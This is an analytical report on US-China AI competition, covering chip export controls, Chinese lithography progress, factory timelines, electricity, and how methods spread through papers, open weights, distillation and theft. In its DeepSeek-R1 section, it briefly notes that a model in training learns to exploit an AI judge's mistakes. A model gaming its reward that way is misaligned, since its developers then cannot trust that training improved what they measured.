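President Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China should have had an effect quickly. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could legally sell there, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). Alibaba and ByteDance asked about buying it within two days of the announcement. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues calculated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the change would cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

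The rule caps a chip's shipments to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 percent of them (1.7 million) to American buyers, so the cap would be 850,000. Including a similar chip from AMD, the total would be about 890,000 H200 equivalents. CNAS expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so permitted imports could have been 2.3 times domestic output.

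The estimate of Chinese output is the less reliable of the two numbers. CNAS averaged two forecasts, which I infer from its method to be roughly 230,000 and 550,000 H200 equivalents. Permitted sales would be 3.9 times the lower forecast and 1.6 times the higher one. Under either forecast, this one decision could have given China more computing power in a year than its own chip industry would.

H200 chips did not reach China quickly, mainly because Beijing held them back. CNAS reported that in January Chinese customs officials told agents the chips could not enter the country, and the government told companies to buy them only if necessary. Beijing then authorised 400,000 chips for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, but the companies didn't place orders straight away.

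American licensing took time as well. Nvidia started production after the December announcement, then paused it, partly because of long security reviews in Washington, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*. It resumed production in March, once it had licences and orders. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that by mid-May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any.

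On 19 August, 254 days after Trump's announcement, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Their combined total is about 2 percent of what CNAS had thought possible. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. On 17 November, Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth to Chinese customers in the previous quarter.

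The stockpile in Hong Kong shows that manufacturing was not the main obstacle. Nvidia obtained permission and made and shipped hundreds of thousands of chips in less than eleven months. If Beijing had wanted them, most could have been in use in Chinese data centres by the autumn. A leader can therefore lift a restriction quickly and still change little, because the follower has to agree to buy.

### The delays of November 2026

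The November rule requires a licence once a data centre rents Chinese companies the equivalent of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, and it counts linked data centres together, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Earlier that month, Nvidia had already told data-centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

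Within a week, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. The new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot AI rents most of its training capacity and prefers overseas providers. If it lost all access to them, it expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027.

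Tom's Hardware blamed Z.ai's delay on reduced access to chips, but the timing doesn't fit well. The model was due in November, so the causes of its delay must have begun before the rule of 19 November. One of the people who described the delay blamed it partly on American companies' better defences against distillation. So far, people inside the companies have only forecast the new rule's effect, and they have an interest in how Washington sees it.

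Kyle Chan of Brookings expects defences against distillation to affect Chinese models sooner than the loss of rented computing power. He told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that the defences affect post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks, so they can slow the next minor release. Less rented computing power mainly affects pretraining, the long and expensive first stage behind each new flagship. Some data centres that already serve Chinese customers also have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the bureau will judge each request separately. The full effect may therefore appear only in models due in mid-2027.

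If Kimi K4 came six months late and no other Chinese developer released a comparable model in the meantime, China's lag of about six and a half months could nearly double. But another developer may well release one. Three days before the reports about GLM-5.5, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model about a quarter of the planned flagship's size. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times as large.

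### Do controls slow the follower or speed up its substitutes?

Critics argue that the controls push China to make its own chips and to get by with fewer. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China’s local production push* (2026) finds that China has accelerated its drive for self-sufficiency since the first American restrictions in 2019. Supporters reply that for years Chinese chips will fall far short of what developers need. Both can be right, because a shortage can slow developers now and still create a stronger chip industry later.

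The evidence for a shortage is strong. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026, sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Companies with good domestic substitutes would not pay that. Moonshot also expects that computing capacity inside China could not replace the capacity it rents abroad.

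Chinese chip production is growing, but more slowly than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, projected that the total computing power of the chips Huawei produces would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. More wafers also don't help much if memory limits production. SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could in principle make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year, far more than the available memory could support.

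Critics have better evidence on software. Jin and colleagues tracked how often developers copied public software projects for language models to work on them. Around major US policy changes, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save computing power. The difference between the two countries makes it less likely that a worldwide boom in AI explains the whole increase in China, but other changes that affected China alone, such as the government's growing support for open-source AI, could also explain it. The number of copies also doesn't measure how good the resulting models are.

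Both sides of the debate over the controls have used Z.ai as an example. *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, called the controls counterproductive because Z.ai had released a competitive model, GLM-4.5, about six months after the United States blacklisted the company. But the article noted that the model ran on eight Nvidia H20s. The model was therefore a success for efficient design on American chips, and gave no sign that Chinese chips had replaced them. Fifteen months later, Z.ai's flagship model was behind schedule.

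The shrinking American lead is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts put the lead at three years or more in late 2022, and that it had seemingly shrunk to weeks by July 2026. But measurements on broad sets of tests showed a lead of more than four months at that date. Even a real fall from years to months wouldn't show that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have moved with unlimited chips.

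The H200 decision tested a related claim, that selling chips to China would slow its push for independence. That argument seems to have persuaded American officials, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The Institute for Progress had predicted that Beijing would use purchasing rules to keep up demand for domestic chips whatever Washington did, and the chips waiting in Hong Kong support that prediction. Beijing accepted a shortage in 2026 to protect its own chipmakers. Selling more chips would therefore probably do little to slow China's switch to domestic chips, while any chips Beijing let in would help Chinese developers immediately.

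Much now depends on whether Chinese developers can train a leading model on Chinese chips. DeepSeek tried and failed in 2025, but it and Z.ai are now working with Huawei on systems built around Huawei's Ascend chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. If they can, the controls will have delayed Chinese developers for a few years and helped create a market for Huawei. If they can't, the chip shortage will hold Chinese developers back more as the older Nvidia chips in China fall further behind Nvidia's new ones.

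## How long it takes to build chip factories, machines and data centres

China can make up for missing foreign AI chips only by producing more of its own. That takes lithography machines to print the circuits, a factory to hold the machines, memory and packaging to turn the printed silicon into a working part, and a data centre with electricity to run it. Builders can work on several of these at once, but chip production can't start until the factory has its lithography machines, and the data centre needs chips before it can operate.

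### From lithography machine to data centre

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines send the light through water. They can make 7-nanometre chips, the most advanced generation that China produces in quantity, by printing one layer of the chip in several passes. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength and print finer patterns in a single pass.

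Even customers with money and permission to buy an EUV machine have to wait for one. ASML makes only about 70 a year, according to The Korea Herald, and Samsung recently ordered around 20 for a single site. China cannot buy any, so it has to develop its own, which takes far longer than any other step in the supply chain.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American think tank RAND, gives a construction time of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. These ranges are only a rough guide, because Sytsma took them from three sources, one of them the memory maker Micron, for use in an economic model. Recent projects mostly fit the ranges, with some informative exceptions.

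| Project | Start | First output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona factory | announced May 2020 | late 2024 | about 4.5 years |
| TSMC, second Arizona factory | announced December 2022 | planned for late 2027 | about 5 years |
| Micron, New York | announced October 2022 | planned for 2030 | 7 to 8 years |
| Intel, Ohio | announced January 2022 | postponed to 2030 or 2031 | 8 to 10 years |
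| YMTC, third Wuhan factory | company set up September 2025 | planned for 2027 | 1.3 to 2.3 years |
| OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas | construction began June 2024 | September 2025 | 1.25 years |

Construction itself caused little of the delay in the two slowest projects. Intel postponed its Ohio factory because it was short of money and customers, and Micron broke ground in New York only in January 2026, after more than three years of permits and preparation. The fastest factory, by the Chinese memory maker YMTC, is still only a plan, but its schedule is in line with earlier construction times. *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), by John VerWey of Georgetown University, found that between 2010 and 2020 factories in the United States took an average of 918 days from the start of construction to production, and those in China took 675. RAND's lower bound of 2.5 years is therefore about right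 for an American factory but too long for a Chinese one.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, and the factories that make this memory compete for the same machines. The South Korean company SK hynix started building its M15X memory factory in April 2024 and opened the first clean room 18 months later. The Korea Herald reports that the company will keep receiving EUV machines for that factory and another site until the end of 2026. A packaging plant then has to join the memory to the processor.

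Data centres are the quickest of these buildings to put up, and a developer can finish sooner than RAND's range by using an existing building. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis, which it said took 122 days. Only a company that already has the chips and can find the power can do this.

The data centre can be built at the same time as the chip factory, so the total time depends on the factory. A fast American project would need 30 months to build the factory, three or four more for the first wafers to go through hundreds of processing steps, and perhaps two for packaging and installation. The total is about three years, more than five times China's current lag of six and a half months in AI models. A new factory therefore can't close such a gap quickly, though it may determine who is ahead in the 2030s.

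### What money can speed up

In *Research and Innovation in the Modern Corporation* (1971), the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues asked managers what particular innovations would have cost if the firm had taken more or less time over them. By the managers' estimates, working faster raised the cost, and each further month saved tended to cost more than the last. Firms in a hurry pay for several approaches at once because they can't wait to see which one works. They also start building before the design is finished, and then have to redo some of the work.

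A formula with this shape is

C = V · exp(φ / (t/α − 1)),

where C is the cost, t the time taken, V the cost with unlimited time, α the shortest possible time, and φ a number that sets how steeply haste raises the bill. Take an invented factory with V = $10 billion, α = 24 months and φ = 0.2.

| Time allowed | Cost | Extra cost per month saved |
|---|---|---|
| 48 months | $12.2 billion | |
| 36 months | $14.9 billion | $0.2 billion |
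| 30 months | $22.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 27 months | $49.5 billion | $9.1 billion |

No amount of money can get this factory finished in 24 months. A rich government can spend more to avoid the delays that a poor or cautious builder would face, but extra spending saves little time once the project is close to the minimum build time.

Learning is also hard to speed up by spending more. In a 1989 article on how firms build up assets that rivals can't buy, Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool argued that a firm that spends twice as much on research for half as long ends up with less know-how. They called this a time compression diseconomy, and compared the firm to a student who can't learn as much in one year as in two by doubling every input except time.

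Lithography involves a lot of this kind of learning. The mirrors in an EUV machine take months to make. Suppose a test of a new mirror takes three months and each design depends on the result of the last test. With ten times the money, a laboratory could try ten designs in each round, but it would still get only four rounds a year. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) notes that ASML delivered EUV prototypes to customers in 2007 and 2008. Chipmakers then needed more than ten years of joint work with ASML before they could mass-produce chips with the technology.

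### China's EUV programme

China's attempt to build an EUV machine is probably the largest current test of how much a state can speed up that learning. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025, mainly citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the project.

The programme is a package because it works on several inputs at once, although the government runs it as a single project coordinated by Huawei. In 2019 China began recruiting chip experts abroad, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. The recruits included retired ASML engineers, some working under false names. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk. The team salvages components from old ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes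 through intermediaries that hide the real buyer.

About six years after the recruitment drive began, the team had a machine that fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light. It hasn't made a working chip. Its main weakness is the optics, because the team has struggled to obtain anything like the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 is more realistic. A working chip is also a long way from commercial production, which requires a machine to print thousands of wafers a week with few faults.

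News reports from October 2026 describe a component for EUV machines, a light source exhibited by the start-up Langdao Silex. The company says it produces more than 15 watts and runs for over 100 hours, and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Power limits how quickly a machine can expose wafers. If a machine handles 160 wafers an hour at 500 watts, it would handle about five at 15 watts.

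The real shortfall is probably larger. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that Langdao measured the power at the plasma that emits the light, before any losses on the way to the wafer. ASML measures it closer to the wafer. Langdao also exhibited the source switched off. With those caveats, the output is similar to that of ASML's 2007 demonstration machines, whose sources produced about 10 watts.

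In November a second start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million for its own light source, less than 3 percent of the price of one ASML EUV machine. Its prototype can already help inspect chips for defects and develop photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings on wafers, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. The hurried firms Mansfield studied also ran parallel projects like these, which reduce the risk that one failure stops everything but spread engineers and money more thinly.

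Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in the autumn that China was developing EUV machines but gave no timetable, as Lianhe Zaobao's *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备* reported. Yu also acknowledged that the country's advanced chip factories can't keep up with demand, including demand for Huawei's own AI chips. Huawei is meanwhile looking for ways to do without EUV machines. Its new phone processor stacks layers of circuits, which shortens the distance signals travel and improves performance without finer printing.

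### The older machines are closer

Progress on immersion DUV is much more concrete. In July 2026 the state-owned company Aishengna began producing these machines in Shanghai and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). The company was less than three years old, but it had absorbed teams from two older lithography firms, Yuliangsheng and SMEE. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or about 45 a year, so the 2027 target is less than half of that yearly average.

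The machines need further testing and still depend on foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan and that the 2027 target assumes a domestic parts industry that doesn't exist yet. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the best-known Chinese design, by Yuliangsheng, uses projection lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. A team can build a prototype from whatever parts it finds, but it can't build hundreds of machines that way.

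Huawei may have contributed most by getting chipmakers to try Chinese machines. A factory manager who can get an ASML machine has good reason to avoid an unproven Chinese one, which will ruin more wafers, but its maker can't improve it unless real factories use it. Stanciuc reports that Huawei invests in the suppliers and helps place their machines in factories, including SMIC's. This removes a delay that research money alone would not have removed.

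### Forecasts and how analysts make them

Forecasts of Chinese lithography seem to disagree by more than ten years, but much of the disagreement comes from the events they describe.

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| People close to the project | | working chips from the prototype by 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | fully Chinese machines by 2030 | pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
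| UBS | high-volume production in 2028 to 2031 | unlikely before 2036 |
| Ahn Jin-ho, Hanyang University | | high-volume machine unlikely before about 2036 |
| AI Futures Project, counting from the start of the industry | 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale in 2032 to 2038 | 5-nanometre chips at commercial scale in 2038 to 2044 |
| AI Futures Project, counting from today's machines | the same in 2033 to 2036 | the same in 2037 to 2039 |

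ASML had machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel's forecast for 2030 is compatible with commercial production in either the early 2030s or the 2040s.

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, uses the most explicit method. It starts from a reference class with one member, ASML's history. A reference class is a set of past cases that gives a first estimate before the forecaster considers what is special about the new case.

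The first version counts from the start of each industry. Commercial EUV development began in 1997 with an American research consortium, and TSMC used the machines for 5-nanometre chips in 2020, 23 years later. If China also takes 23 years, it would reach the same point in 2038 if its effort began in 2015, when a national plan made EUV a goal, or in 2044 if the effort began in earnest in 2021.

The second version compares Chinese machines with earlier ASML machines. The AI Futures Project judges the Shenzhen prototype roughly equivalent to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML took another 12 to 14 years to reach 5-nanometre production, so at the same pace the 2025 prototype would get there between 2037 and 2039. For DUV, the project treats Yuliangsheng's machine as equivalent to a 2007 ASML model and adds eight to 11 years.

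Both versions set China's catch-up time equal to its lag, which assumes that China will move as fast as ASML did. If China moves one and a half times as fast, it catches up in 8 to 9.3 years instead of 12 to 14 and reaches commercial EUV in 2033 or 2034. If it moves at two thirds of ASML's speed, it reaches commercial EUV between 2043 and 2046.

There are good reasons to expect China to move faster than ASML did. ASML spent years trying to produce its light from xenon before it switched to tin, and China can skip that step. China can also hire people who have built the machines, steal designs, and use AI for the software and simulations. Chinese suppliers know that EUV works and that the state will pay. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese demand could exceed 100 machines a year, whereas ASML at first sold tens.

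Other differences slow China down. ASML could rely on Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, both world leaders before the work on EUV began. Chinese firms supply less than 1 percent of the photoresists for the main types of DUV machine and have barely started on those for EUV. ASML also tested its machines with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, whose engineers could tell a lithography fault from a fault in another step. SMIC has less experience, and export controls limit its access to the other advanced tools it needs for such tests.

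The reference class is also biased because it includes only ASML, which succeeded. Nikon and Canon once dominated lithography but never brought an EUV machine to market, so an estimate based on ASML alone leaves out the chance of failure. Matching the Chinese prototype to ASML's progress in 2006 may be generous too, since the prototype depends on salvaged parts. Reuters dates ASML's first working prototype to 2001. If the Shenzhen machine is closer to that one, the same method gives about 2044.

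UBS, a Swiss bank, compares China's overall ability in lithography with ASML's in 2004, though Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* quotes the bank's analyst, Francois-Xavier Bouvignies, as saying only that China seems to be at a similar stage. ASML needed about 15 more years to mass-produce EUV machines. If China took as long from 2026, it would do so in about 2041. According to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), the bank relies heavily on a surge in Chinese patents, especially for light sources and lasers. Patents are an unreliable measure of progress, because companies that depend on state funding have reason to file many, which would make China look more advanced than it is, while a secret laboratory may file few, which would make China look less advanced.

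Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks China could demonstrate an EUV machine once but probably won't have one fit for mass production within a decade, because controlling the particles and hydrogen inside it takes decades of accumulated experience. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), he suggests that China announces prototypes partly to persuade the United States to lift its restrictions. His forecast could prove too pessimistic. He points to the failure of Nikon and Canon, but neither company had a working machine to copy or former ASML engineers to explain it. He also said he had yet to hear of mass production with an earlier Chinese DUV machine, but deliveries planned for this year may soon weaken that argument.

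UBS, Ahn and the AI Futures Project agree that China is unlikely to have commercial EUV machines before the second half of the 2030s. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because all three rely on ASML's experience. Still, the evidence on the light source and the optics is consistent with that date, and the October news gives no reason to expect it sooner. For DUV, the start of production in July makes the early end of the AI Futures Project's range, around 2032 or 2033, more likely than its midpoint of about 2035. The number of machines SMIC uses to fill customer orders will be a better measure of progress than any announcement.

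### The CHIPS Act and TSMC in Arizona

The United States trails Taiwan in making advanced chips. The US CHIPS and Science Act, signed in August 2022, offered $39 billion in subsidies for factories and a tax credit for investment. The best-known result is TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona.

It is hard to credit the CHIPS Act with TSMC's first Arizona factory, because TSMC announced the factory in May 2020, 27 months before the act became law, although the company was already counting on public support. Construction began in 2021. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. The Commerce Department completed its award of $6.6 billion in November 2024, 27 months after the act became law. By then the factory was beginning volume production, slightly ahead of the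 revised schedule.

The subsidy did more for TSMC's later factories. The company announced a second factory in December 2022 and a third in April 2024, when it reached a preliminary agreement on the subsidy. As of early 2026, it planned to start volume production at the second factory in the latter half of 2027, about five years after President Biden signed the act.

The United States has gained a great deal of capacity but has hardly reduced its lag behind Taiwan, which kept advancing while the Arizona factories were being built. The first Arizona factory makes a generation of chips that TSMC introduced in Taiwan in 2020, so it started about four and a half years behind. The second will make 3-nanometre chips, which Taiwan has produced since late 2022, and will start nearly five years behind.

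Arizona was a favourable case because TSMC could buy every machine it needed and had already learned to use them elsewhere. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the share of usable chips in early Arizona production was about four percentage points higher than at similar factories in Taiwan. China's EUV programme has no willing partner to supply the machines or the experience, so Arizona's four and a half years are closer to a minimum for China than to a forecast.

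Arizona also shows how one missing step can hold up the rest. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first American-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, but the advanced packaging for such chips was still done in Taiwan. That same month the packaging company Amkor broke ground on a plant near Phoenix, which it expected to open in early 2028. Until such a plant opens, the United States can make the most valuable part of an AI chip but depends on Taiwan to finish it.

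### Electricity

China adds electricity supply much faster than the United States. It added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States added about 49. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time, so the difference in usable electricity is smaller than the ninefold difference in capacity. But China also builds steady sources faster. Its nuclear reactors typically take five to six years, while the third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took ten.

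In the United States, delays to new power plants start well before construction. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical power plant completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. A data centre built in 15 months can therefore wait years for a new plant to supply it. Some developers install their own gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis, but manufacturers of large turbines have long waiting lists.

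For now, the extra electricity helps Chinese AI little, because China is short of chips. An H200 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server. If China had received all the roughly 890,000 H200 equivalents that CNAS estimated the American rules allowed, the chips would have needed about 1.2 gigawatts, or 0.3 percent of the generating capacity China added in 2024.

Plentiful power makes weaker chips more useful. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a 2025 system that links 384 of its AI chips, delivered 1.7 times the computing power of a comparable Nvidia system but used almost four times as much electricity. That would be a serious drawback where power is scarce, but in China it is mostly an extra cost. Domestic factories can therefore add useful computing power long before their chips match Nvidia's.

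Power shortages could matter more by slowing the leader. If two programmes are 12 points apart and both advance 2 points a month, a shortage that halved the leader's speed would let the follower catch up in a year without adopting any new policy.

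## How research results and skilled people reach the follower

A research result can reach other countries the day it is published, while a chip factory takes years to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek took about four months, from September 2024 to January 2025, to reproduce an American advance whose details OpenAI had kept secret. How much a follower gains depends on what information gets out and whether its own researchers can use it.

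### Why following is usually faster than leading

The follower can skip experiments that the leader has already seen fail. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas for improving a model, only one of them works, and each takes two months to test. A leader that tests them one at a time in random order needs 11 months on average, while a follower that learns which idea worked needs two. A follower that can only narrow the choice to five ideas needs six months on average. Even knowing that a solution exists helps, because managers are more willing to pay for a search they know can succeed.

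In most industries the saving is smaller than in this example. Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues reported in 1981 that firms imitating 48 new products needed on average about 70 percent of the innovator's time and 65 percent of its costs. An imitator knows what to make, but still has to design it and set up production.

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron applied a similar argument to whole countries in a 1952 essay, *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*. Germany and Russia industrialised after Britain and could borrow machines and methods that British firms had spent decades developing. Gerschenkron thought these "advantages of backwardness" explained why latecomers often grew in sudden spurts. The further behind a country was, the more it could borrow. But latecomers also had to make up for what they lacked. Gerschenkron's examples were the German investment banks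 and the Russian state, which raised capital on a scale that British industry had not needed.

Borrowing also takes skill. In 1990 the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the idea of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. A firm that does its own research therefore gets new results and becomes better at using other people's. By the same reasoning, a country where nobody has trained a large model would gain little from a paper on how to train one better.

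### Six channels and their delays

The channels of diffusion differ in what they carry as well as in speed. The delays below are rough.

| Channel | What the follower gets | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | methods and results the leader chose to publish | days to read, weeks or months to reproduce |
| Open-weight models | a working model to run and alter | days |
| Products on sale | proof that something is possible, with hints about how | days for the proof, months to reproduce it |
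| Distillation | some of a stronger model's skills | about two months in one early case |
| People who change jobs | know-how that nobody wrote down | months to hire, about ten years to train |
| Theft | files, code or weights | unknown |

Papers now give a follower less information than they used to. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and anyone could start using it that week. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, the amount of data or the length of training for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). Patents spread knowledge too slowly to replace papers. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) finds that most AI patents receive their first citation from a later patent two to three years after publication.

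Open-weight models spread almost at once. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American developers adopt them at similar rates just after release. In November 2023, the eight-month-old Chinese start-up 01.AI reached the top of a ranking of open models. The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* reported that its system used some technology from LLaMA, a model by the American company Meta. The founder, Kai-Fu Lee, replied that 01.AI had trained the model from scratch with its own data, and that this mattered more. Both statements can be true, since a company can borrow a design and do the training itself.

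A follower can distill the leader's model with only a customer's access to it. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training an Alibaba model partly on about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 two months before the researchers described this work. They also warned that developers who rely too much on distillation will depend on other companies' breakthroughs.

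Theft is the hardest channel to time, because victims often find out late or never. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 files about the company's AI chips and data centres, starting in May 2022. No public evidence links those files to a leading Chinese model. Soviet atomic espionage is the best-known case in which theft helped a national programme.

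A leader that closes one channel may push the follower into another. Tobin, in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*, reported that when OpenAI cut off access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers switched to open models, at that time mostly Meta's. A single measure against diffusion therefore slows the follower only to the extent that the next-best channel is worse.

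### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, and released an early version called o1-preview. Competitors could read in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that the company had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, to improve the "chain of thought" that o1 writes before it answers. Accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think. OpenAI also published test scores and a few sample chains of thought. It kept back the algorithm and the training data, and it hid the raw chains of thought from users, in part to protect its competitive advantage.

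| Date | Event | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning | seven months before |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of its own reasoning model | 69 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, built on the base model that R1 also uses | 105 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights and a paper | 130 |

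DeepSeek already had GRPO, which scores each of a model's answers against its other answers to the same question. This saves the computing power that a second model would need to estimate the scores. DeepSeek's researchers still had to find out what to reward. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how they rewarded correct final answers in a fixed format and did not constrain the reasoning. They did not use another AI model to judge the reasoning, because a model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so the team added several more stages of training to produce R1.

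R1 solved 79.8 percent of the AIME problems, compared with the 74.4 percent OpenAI had reported for o1 in September. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, below both o1 (77.3) and o1-preview (73.3). Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little. But DeepSeek had clearly caught up in competition mathematics, though not yet in science.

The 130 days only roughly measure how long imitation takes. DeepSeek had been applying reinforcement learning to mathematics since at least February 2024, so it did not start from nothing in September. It also had a preview ready after 69 days. Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023 and later linked it to o1, so OpenAI's own work took longer, at least ten months.

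The additional training was also cheap. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put it at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. By these figures, which exclude salaries and the purchase of chips, the step that DeepSeek could learn from o1 added only about 5 percent to the cost of a model it was building anyway. A follower without such a base model, or without a team experienced in reinforcement learning, might have read the same announcement and produced nothing comparable by January.

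Knowledge then flowed back to the leader. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by publishing its method. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

### The 2026 dispute over distillation

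The US government blames much of China's progress on distillation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the activity had begun by late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

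The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* reported that the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to its use to extract restricted capabilities. Such extraction spares Chinese developers much of the research, computing power and electricity that a leading model requires.

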